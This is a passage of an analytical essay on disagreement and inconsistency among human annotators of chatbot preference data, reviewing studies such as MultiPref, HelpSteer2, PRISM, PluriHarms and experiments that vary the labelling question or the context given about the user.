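Plant offers several pieces of evidence. In a study by the economist Andrew Oswald, people marked their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and their marks rose almost linearly with their measured height. Immigrants to Canada from over 100 countries report much the same life satisfaction as other Canadians, which would be surprising if they had arrived with different scales and kept using them. Some evidence suggests that people also understand the word "good" similarly. In 2018 YouGov surveys, people rated words from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and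 "good" averaged 6.92 in the UK and 7.08 in the US.

The height study is weaker evidence than it looks, because Oswald asked people to rate their height relative to their own gender. This gave them a comparison class, which the labelling question leaves out. The YouGov figures are averages, and two countries can have the same average even if people within each disagree. Plant also acknowledges that people seem to judge "perfect health" relative to their age group, and that in one small study American students rated their happiness against their own past. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* cites vignette studies, mostly about health, in which sex, education and work status affected how people used the scale.

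Plant distrusts the vignette studies. In one, Germans judged how satisfied John was with his life. John was a 63-year-old widower with heart problems and just enough money, whose grandchildren visited regularly. About 30% said he was satisfied or very satisfied, and another 30% said dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. King and colleagues' method would treat this as a difference in how people use the words. Plant finds it more plausible that the respondents disagree about how John's life is going.

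This seems right about John, whose life is good in some ways and bad in others. It is less convincing for anchors that differ only in their number of errors. If two annotators rank five such anchors in the same order but one rates them all a point lower, a difference in standards is the simpler explanation. If they rank the anchors differently, a difference in standards alone can't explain the disagreement.

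Even if Plant is right about scales, the argument doesn't extend easily to choices. Plant sets aside what people take "happy" to mean and assumes they are all answering the same question. A choice between two responses also has no scale endpoints for annotators to agree on. They might instead have the same typical user in mind, but it isn't obvious who that would be for the wine prompt.

Plant also suggests a test that would suit annotators well. Some people would rate their happiness on an unlabelled scale, and others on scales where 10 means "the happiest you've been so far" or "the happiest any human has ever been". The labelled scale whose answers are closest to those on the unlabelled one probably matches how people read the scale by default. Researchers could find annotators' default comparison class the same way, by defining the top of one scale as the best answer the annotator has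 seen from a chatbot and the top of another as the best an expert could write.

### A direct test

An experiment could separate most of the six explanations at once. It would need a set of target pairs in which response A is more accurate and response B is clearer. All annotators would judge the same target pairs, but the researchers would randomly vary three things:

- Before the target pairs, annotators read either strong or weak responses. The weak ones are as clear as the strong ones but contain errors ranging from trivial to serious.
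- Annotators either rate both responses in each target pair or choose between them.
- The labelling question is either bare ("Which response is better?") or specified ("Which response is better for someone who needs to act on it straight away?"), with matching versions for the ratings.

This makes eight groups. Participants who rate the responses should see both on screen, as those who choose between them do. Otherwise, a difference between ratings and choices could come from evaluating the responses separately rather than jointly.

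If only the standard shifts, ratings will be higher after weak responses but the share of annotators choosing A will stay the same. If the weights shift, that share will change. The range rule from the earlier examples predicts that fewer annotators will choose A after the weak responses, because wide variation in accuracy makes A's lead look small. But annotators who have read a string of errors might become more alert to them and choose A more often. The researchers should commit to one prediction before they collect data, or they could count a change in either direction as support.

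Stating a purpose in the question helps distinguish the other explanations. If the surroundings affect choices only because the bare question doesn't say how much each quality should count, they should matter less once the purpose is stated. If the surroundings never mattered but annotators agree more once they know the purpose, the annotators were probably interpreting the prompts differently. Disagreement looks like taste if it persists when the surroundings change and the purpose is stated, and recurs on a retest.

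Fatigue could look like annotators giving more weight to clarity. Suppose 70% of fresh annotators would choose response A over a clearer response B. Tired annotators who click at random would pull that share towards 50%, as a real shift towards clarity could. Researchers should therefore include pairs in which most people initially prefer the clearer response. A real shift would raise that response's share further above 50%, while random clicking would bring it closer to 50%. A few pairs with an obvious winner would also catch careless annotators.

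The experiment needs a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a change from 50% to 60%, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 independent judgments per group. Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because someone who values accuracy in one pair will tend to value it in the next. If each annotator judges 10 pairs and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many judgments, or about 1,080 from 108 annotators in each group.

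Testing whether the specified question removes the effect takes roughly twice as many judgments per group, because it compares two differences instead of two percentages. Finding no change in choices also wouldn't rule out a small shift. With 385 independent judgments per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points either way, so even a result of exactly zero would be compatible with a 5-point weight shift.

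## Disagreement and inconsistency in preference datasets

Without running that experiment, researchers can still look for traces of shifting comparison classes in existing data. Most developers publish only one combined label per pair, which makes this hard because it hides any disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual labels behind two large datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tried to work out why annotators had disagreed.

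### Pairs that divide annotators

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing one response or calling a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains NVIDIA's helpfulness ratings for about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from these ratings, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also put back the pairs that NVIDIA had removed for high disagreement.

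A pair counted as divided if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the figures above 0.8 that NVIDIA reports for its filtered preference data.

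To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What divides annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
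| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Underspecified task | Each response fits a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Mistakes that annotators miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
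| Complying or refusing | One response helps and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |

The coders didn't always agree either. Their kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Because the samples were small, each percentage in the table could also be off by about ten points.

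Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. That seems right but limited, because the coders were explaining the disagreements from the texts without knowing what the annotators were thinking. For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors in 356 words, and the other used 53. As with the wine-stain answers, someone might prefer the short one because of taste, a weight shift or a different idea of what the user needs, and the label "verbosity" fits all three reasons.

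### Which causes could involve a comparison class

Complexity is probably the best candidate. Another MultiPref user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One response brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other kept to the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics to a cat. An annotator who compares the responses to popular science books may weigh technical depth differently from one who compares them to physics lectures. Length and format are also plausible candidates, since the right choice of each depends on what the response is for.

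Annotators can also disagree because a task is underspecified. A HelpSteer2 prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited. Annotators who disagree about that pair probably disagree about what the user wanted, and telling them to compare the responses with typical chatbot answers wouldn't help. Disagreements about refusals mostly look like differences in values. An annotator who misses an error has made a mistake, but one who notices it and doesn't much mind might be judging by a different standard.

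Verbosity, format and complexity together affect between 38% and 68% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on in MultiPref, and between 44% and 86% in HelpSteer2. The ranges are wide because the three causes overlap to an unknown extent. If differing comparison classes can divide annotators only through these causes, they do so in at most roughly 27% of all pairs in MultiPref and 21% in HelpSteer2. The true share is probably a lot lower, because disagreements that come from ordinary taste would be given the same codes.

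### Confident scores on divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give nearly equal scores to two responses that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on top of Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most called a tie.

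They also checked whether a small gap between the two responses' scores could flag the divided pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. The Bradley-Terry models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made little difference. A model that predicted both the average and the spread of annotators' judgments did somewhat better, at 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was just as good at predicting which response annotators chose.

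AI judges had a similar problem. A standard judging setup picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs on which annotators were divided and in 73% of pairs on which they agreed. On ambiguous prompts, a judge gave responses that covered several readings an average score of 8.5 out of 10, but gave those that asked the user to clarify an average of 6.9, though either approach is reasonable.

### What annotators read

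Coders working from the texts can't tell whether an annotator who chose the shorter response finished reading the longer one. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what annotators read. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each pair.

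Annotators skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. Many of them evidently made up their minds partway through. This could matter for long responses, where the detail that justifies the length may come last. But skimming doesn't seem to be what divided annotators, because those who disagreed had covered 57% of the words and those who agreed had covered 58%. (Nobody gets near 100%, since readers barely pause on words like "the".)

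Annotators who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and more often went back and forth between the two responses. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign of indecision. Annotators with no real preference might behave this way, but two responses of similar quality would also slow everyone down and divide them, whatever standards they used.

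Annotators went back to the prompt in only 26% of cases, so most of them probably kept their first idea of what the user wanted. They also focused on very different words. Of all the words that either of two annotators focused on, both focused on just 16% when they agreed and 13% when they disagreed. This low overlap could come from annotators caring about different qualities or from random variation in how people move a mouse.

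Agreement was low overall, with an alpha of 0.25. The new annotators matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. Anthropic reported 63% agreement for its annotators in 2022, and agreement among OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators was about 73%.

### Similar prompts, different scores

Preference datasets rarely include the repeat judgments needed to show whether a person's standard changes, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for accidental repeats.

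For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then talked with language models about topics of their choice and rated each response by dragging a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, so participants had to supply their own comparison class.

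In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. These are ratings of prompts, not responses, so they bear on "better" only indirectly. But "harmful" is also a gradable adjective, and this scale had a fixed example at each end, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with a very serious crime at 100.

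Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Some of the ratings counted as inconsistent in the PluriHarms figure are sensible. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and by Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis, only three of those pairs ask for the same thing. In the other four, one prompt is more harmful. For example, two prompts asked what a school records about its pupils, but one asked for more personal details, and annotators rated it 23 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it deserved a higher score, yet a gap of that size counts as inconsistent in the headline figure. In the three equivalent pairs, which are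 a better guide, 71% of annotators' scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 apart.

For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 similar pairs, 20% of them inconsistent, but their robustness check with the same similarity threshold reports 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 head-to-head comparisons between models in PRISM, which is close enough to 43,933 to suggest that the larger pool consists mainly of different responses to the same prompt. People have good reason to score those differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, a figure that is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20% and may come from the larger pool.

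### One greeting, three scores

From the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
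| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

These cases can't show how common each type is among annotators' ratings, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They also had to infer the causes, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as support for their categories, but it follows almost automatically from the method, because a coder who thinks nobody can hold a stable preference about a greeting will classify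 every greeting as a non-attitude.

People can have preferences about greetings if they see several at once, and PRISM's participants saw responses from up to four models together in the first turn of each conversation. Kirk and colleagues mention that when one person entered similar prompts more than once, the prompts were mostly greetings, so some participants evidently opened several conversations with "Hello". The same "Hi there!" could have appeared beside three warmer replies in one conversation, a mixture of warmer and clumsier ones in the next, and three clumsy ones in the last. A participant who used the whole slider to separate the replies might then have scored it 10, 50 and 100, as range-frequency theory would predict. The scores would reflect how the greeting compared with the other replies each time.

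Participants may also have spread out their scores to choose which model continued the conversation. The model that scored highest in the first turn supplied all the later responses, so anyone who realised this could pick a model by dragging its slider to the top.

The option set can't explain all 44 cases. After the first turn, participants saw two responses from the same model, which were sometimes identical. In one case, the participant thanked the chatbot for its advice, and the chatbot said it was happy to help with tips on investing. The participant scored one copy of this reply 100 and another 50. Two separate conversations are unlikely to have produced the same sentence, so the two copies were probably side by side on one screen. If so, neither time nor a change in the alternatives can explain the difference in scores.

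Some of these scores may come from participants leaving a slider where it started. Ghafouri and colleagues print nine of the PRISM cases, and four of them include a score of exactly 50. Participants couldn't see the numbers, so they would rarely land on 50 by accident, but an untouched slider would give that score if it started in the middle.

Since PRISM is public, anyone could test the option-set explanation with little effort by checking whether a repeated response scores higher when it appears beside weaker ones. Because so few responses repeat, only a strong effect would be detectable, and even a clear result would be evidence of a standard shift, not a weight shift.

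The PRISM data suggest that people may weigh a chatbot's qualities differently in a particular conversation than in the abstract. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, fluent, creative and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered in their choice of model. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the topics, the models and the design of the task could also be responsible.

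### Wording and harm

The pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms show how much rewording a prompt can change annotators' scores. In one pair, both prompts ask how to override safety systems at a nuclear reactor, and 24% of annotators gave them scores more than 30 points apart, including one who gave 100 and 0. In another pair, about software security, 22% gave scores more than 30 points apart.

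The averages for the software pair were 48 and 49, so the individual swings cancelled out. The averages for the reactor pair were 80 and 65, because the wording shifted people's answers in the same direction. Adding more annotators would fix the first kind of inconsistency but not the second. Averaging would also fail to remove a shift in comparison class that affected most annotators alike, such as one caused by a batch of unusually weak responses.

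Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts for harmfulness. The average score changed by 17.7 points between wordings, and the change was statistically significant for one of the pairs. They add that only about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a score by 15 points or more. Both figures can be right only if those two people changed their scores by a large amount and most of the others changed theirs in the same direction. The survey is too small to establish much.

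The most quoted result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Seventeen verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 17 changes are 11% of the 150 prompts, and the total reaches about 18.6% only when the other 11 are added. Any random half of the annotators would probably flip a few borderline prompts too.

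Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across similar prompts rather than repeated items. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of each annotator's scores within a theme with the spread of a random selection of that annotator's scores. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency.

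A difference in comparison class could produce the same pattern. Suppose one annotator judges a mild question about self-harm against all 150 prompts and gives it a high score, along with everything else on that theme. Another judges it only against other questions about self-harm and gives it a low score because it is relatively harmless among them. The second annotator's scores vary more within the theme and are lower for mild prompts, so on this measure that annotator looks inconsistent and lenient despite applying a clear standard throughout. Filtering out the second annotator would implicitly favor the first annotator's comparison class, though nobody has checked whether annotators in PluriHarms differ in this way.

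Li and colleagues found that annotators who reported more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful. A simple contrast effect would predict the opposite, since an ordinary prompt should seem mild to people who have seen a lot of abuse online. The finding is weak evidence against such an effect, because people who are sensitive to harm may notice more of it online. Annotators' backgrounds also explained little of the variation, about 2% on their own and 7% when combined with one another.

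### Choices that contradict ratings

Preference datasets mostly record choices, and ratings may not predict those choices well. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human annotators and AI judges. Ties may explain some of this disagreement, because two equal ratings can't match a definite choice. But the human annotators also tended to give denser responses higher ratings and to favour accuracy when comparing responses. This is what we would expect from Hsee's experiments if density is easy to judge in a single response and accuracy is easier to judge when comparing two.

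NVIDIA's ratings and comparisons matched much better, perhaps because its annotators reviewed both responses before rating them.

### The same pair three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a test of whether people make the same choices when they judge the same answers twice. The main study asked whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and compared two new answers to each, one of which drew on their personal details. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

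| First judgment | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Some of the other 24 may not have been reversals, since participants could also have switched to "about the same". Even if all 75 judgments were independent, the sample is so small that the overall rate could be about 11 points higher or lower, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants might also be less consistent on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had picked the pairs whose answers differed most.

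The participants in the test had asked the questions themselves, so they shouldn't have had to guess what the user wanted. They are therefore unlikely to have changed their minds because they read the prompt differently. Their needs may have changed, however. For example, someone who has already booked their holiday may care less about a detailed itinerary.

Two very different accounts fit the 68%. In one, everyone leans towards one response in each pair and picks it with probability p each time. The chance of picking the same response twice is then

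p² + (1 − p)²

which comes to 0.68 when p is 0.8. In the other, which is closer to Converse's view of political opinions, 36% of the preferences are fixed and the rest are coin tosses. Half of the coin tosses repeat by luck, so the total is again 0.36 + 0.64 / 2 = 0.68. A weight shift would fit the first account better, with something about each occasion tipping the balance, but the researchers didn't vary what participants saw beforehand.

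They therefore kept only the "much better" judgments to train and test their reward model, which left 291 pairs. Like NVIDIA's filtering, this may also remove the judgments that a change in the comparison class is most likely to reverse.

Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators could come from the kind of inconsistency that the repeat test measures within individual annotators, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. If two people lean towards the same response and each picks it 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs, exactly as often as each agrees with their own earlier choice. Agreement rates between 59% and 73%, like those in the Anthropic and OpenAI data, can therefore occur without any lasting difference in standards between people.

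## Experiments that change the question or add context

Existing labels can show that annotators disagree, but not which question each annotator was answering. Researchers can test which question annotators answer more directly by keeping the responses fixed and changing the labelling question, the instructions or what annotators know about the user. Any consistent difference in the labels must then come from what the researchers changed.

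A more specific labelling question can do several different things. For the two wine-stain responses, it could

- name a dimension: "Which response is easier to follow?"
- name a user or purpose: "Which response is better for someone standing over a fresh spill?"
- name a comparison class: "Compared with a professional cleaner's advice, which response is better?"

Researchers have tested named dimensions and named users, but apparently not named comparison classes.

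### Telling annotators about the user

A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the user has high blood pressure, which the prompt doesn't mention. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such background changes people's judgments. They took 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test language models and kept the 1,881 that three AI models all classified as needing context. The models then wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions, with answers, for each prompt. For a prompt about a holiday in Switzerland, the questions covered the budget, preferred activities and who else was coming.

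People made 2,700 judgments on samples of 100 prompts, covering three pairs of models. In one condition nobody had the context, in another only the annotators had it, and in a third the models also had it when they wrote their responses. Only the first two conditions use the same responses. Three annotators judged each pair of responses in each condition, and the researchers measured agreement as the share of judgments that matched the majority. They also ran the experiment with five AI judges per pair.

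| Models compared | People, no context | People, with context | AI judges, no context | AI judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

Adding context raised agreement by 3 to 5 points among people and by 8 to 11 points among AI judges. Only the increases among AI judges were statistically significant.

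The human agreement figures are also less impressive than they look. Three people tossing coins would score 75% on this measure, because at least two of them always match. If they called a tie a third of the time, they would score 63%. The annotators could call ties but seldom did, so their agreement was probably not far above chance in either condition.

The small increase in agreement, if real, has two possible explanations. Annotators without context may have imagined different users, while the context gave the others the same one. Or the context may have added requirements that are easy to check. Annotators who saw it had to mark whether each response met each requirement before choosing between the responses, which could have made them agree more even if everyone had imagined the same user from the start. A follow-up experiment could ask annotators without context to describe the user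 they imagined, then check whether those with similar descriptions agreed more often.

Malaviya and colleagues report higher agreement, between 79% and 82%, for pairs in which one response met more of the requirements than the other. They attribute these figures to human annotators, but the no-context figures printed beside them exactly match those of the AI judges, so all of them may come from the AI judges.

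### Which model wins

Giving human annotators context about the user did not change the winner in any of the three model comparisons. GPT-4o lost to Gemini by 40% to 49% without context and by 41% to 51% with it. The largest change was a fall in Claude's lead over Llama from 21 points to 9, mainly because ties rose from 4% to 18%. Claude's win rate dropped by 13 points, but the margin of error on that drop is about 15 points. Each of these percentages comes from only 80 to 85 prompts on which a majority of annotators agreed.

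The AI judges changed their verdict on all three pairs. Without context they favoured Gemini over GPT-4o by 14 points, and with context they favoured GPT-4o by 8. (They had rated Claude and Llama almost level to begin with, so that change means less.)

Human annotators reversed two of the three rankings when the models had the context too. GPT-4o then beat Gemini by 53% to 33%. But the models had written new responses, so this result mostly reflects how well each model adapts to a user, rather than whether annotators had been applying the wrong standard.

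Totals like these can also hide changes in individual labels. If context moved ten labels towards GPT-4o and ten away from it, the win rate would stay the same. The share of labels that changed would be more useful for reward modeling than the win rate, because a reward model trains on individual labels.

Annotators explained their choices in writing, and Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the explanations into surface reasons, such as style and length, and content reasons, such as correctness and completeness. Surface reasons were 5 to 7 points less common among annotators who saw the context. The difference could reflect a weight shift, but it could also arise because "follows the context" counted as a content reason, and only annotators who had seen the context could give it.

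If context does change labels, it also needs to be part of the reward model's input, as it is for some newer models. Otherwise, the training data would contain conflicting labels for the same prompt and responses, with nothing to explain the difference.

### One pair of answers, four users

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", which means trying language models on one's own tasks and judging them by feel. They wrote four user personas with different levels of coding experience and had AI judges compare models' answers to standard coding problems from each persona's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise, the judges compared the answers on qualities such as clarity, tone and mental effort, and the researchers combined the verdicts using weights they had set for each persona.

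The table shows how often the first model won when the models had answered the original problems, which didn't mention any persona.

| Models compared | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
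| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 14B | 54% | 62% | 53% | 38% |

In the first row, the winner must have changed between the beginner and the advanced developer in at least 88% of comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues looked at the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B gave tutor-like explanations. Win rates varied much less between personas in the Gemini and Qwen comparisons.

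This is an extreme version of the earlier calculation with accuracy and clarity, and it has the same limitation. The researchers decided what each persona wanted, and one of the qualities they scored was how well the answer fitted the persona's role. The result therefore shows how much the winner can change when the weights change, but not that annotators' weights differ nearly that much.

A small check with people offers some support. Six graduate students judged 24 comparisons on the original problems from the point of view of a beginner or an advanced developer, and they agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time. But these were probably the easy cases, because the researchers had picked shorter comparisons on which at least two AI judges agreed.

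Itzhak and colleagues also rewrote the problems to suit each persona. For the beginner, this raised GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B from 3% to 77%, because the models wrote different answers. Neutral rewording, such as adding "Perform the following task", raised it only to 6%. As in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, giving the models more information about the user had a different effect from giving it to the judges.

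### Asking about a different quality

The largest measured change in human labels comes from Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?* They showed 100 university students and graduates 400 pairs of answers to questions from online forums, with one answer in each pair from a forum user and the other from an AI system. For every pair, all 100 annotators said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse.

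In 195 of the 400 pairs, or 49%, the majority judged one answer more human-looking but preferred the other. This happened most often, in 57% of pairs, when the researchers hadn't tried to make the AI answer more natural. People judged only 7% of those AI answers more human-looking than the real one but preferred 60% of them. With 100 votes on every pair, random errors by individuals can't explain much of the difference between the two judgments.

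Annotators saw the two questions on the same page, with instructions to treat them as separate judgments. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that one answer may have influenced the other. Some may have exaggerated the difference because they saw both questions together.

The result is weak evidence of what people mean by "better". Someone can be taller but younger than a friend without "taller" being ambiguous. Likewise, labels that change when the question names another dimension show that annotators read the question, not that they were split between the two dimensions when the question named neither.

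The evidence is more relevant when both questions are plausible readings of "better". In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited people experienced in giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, to rank replies to posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each post had four replies: two from Reddit users, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. The annotators ranked the replies for overall effectiveness and then for likely long-term benefit. The AI replies ranked higher on both questions, but their lead was larger for long-term benefit.

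In a second study, Kumar and colleagues compared replies that an AI model had revised. Revised human comments ranked highest for overall effectiveness, and revised GPT-4o replies ranked highest for long-term benefit. A developer's choice of the best source of advice would therefore depend on which question annotators were asked. Annotators asked only for the "better" reply might judge by either criterion or some mixture of the two, but testing this would require asking another group that question.

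### A bare question and two specific ones

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) did include a bare question, but its task involved no language. Participants learned how many points each event was worth, then compared two short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Since everyone had learned the same scoring, differences in taste should have mattered much less than they do with chatbot responses.

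People could compare the paths in at least two ways. They could add up the points each path earned, which the researchers call partial return. Or they could ask how far each path fell short of the best possible play, which is its regret:

regret = best possible score from the start − (points earned on the path + best possible score from where the path ends)

Suppose each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. The vehicle starts four moves from the destination, so the best possible score is 46. Path A wanders for three moves, picks up two coins and ends five moves away. Path B heads straight for the destination and stops one move short. (The paths are invented, but the points come from an example in the paper.)

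| Path | Points earned | Best possible score from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 46 − (−1 + 45) = 2 |
| B | −3 | 50 − 1 = 49 | 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 |

A is better on points earned and B is better on regret.

The ranking reverses because regret also depends on where each path ends. Regret measures each path against the best the vehicle could have done, which seems to bring in a comparison class. But both paths start in the same place, so this benchmark is 46 for both and cancels out when someone compares them. In the terms used for adjectives, the benchmark only sets a standard, while the end position is an extra dimension.

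The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three questions, with nine people in each group:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes made people more likely to choose the path that earned more points, a small but statistically significant effect. Asking about decision-making made them slightly more likely to choose the path with less regret, but not significantly. One reason may be that people asked which path they preferred already tended to choose the one with less regret, so the question about decision-making could change fewer choices.

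This is therefore the best evidence so far on how people interpret a bare question. Participants seem to have had a default reading, and a few words could move some of their choices away from it. However, the statistical tests compared individual choices, which aren't independent when the same person makes them, and each group had only nine people, so the result is less secure than it appears.

A follow-up experiment shows that the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. They expected the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The question did this only slightly, but it significantly moved choices towards regret, which measures decision quality in this version of the task. The question about decision-making,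 which they had written to move choices towards regret, had no significant effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the distinction between points and regret mostly disappears in ordinary chatbot training, where annotators judge a single response instead of a sequence of decisions. They expect it to matter more for language models trained on longer tasks. An annotator who reviews an AI agent's work on a software project, for example, might reward what the agent has finished so far or how well it has prepared for the remaining work.

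### Rewording or instructing

Training had a stronger effect than rewording. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants to calculate either points earned or regret, then gave them practice with feedback. With ten people per group, both kinds of training clearly changed choices in the intended direction. When participants trained on one game and were tested on another, training in points earned still worked but training in regret didn't. The people trained to calculate regret also reported more trouble concentrating.

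An older experiment on hate speech separates rewording from instruction more clearly. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
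| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

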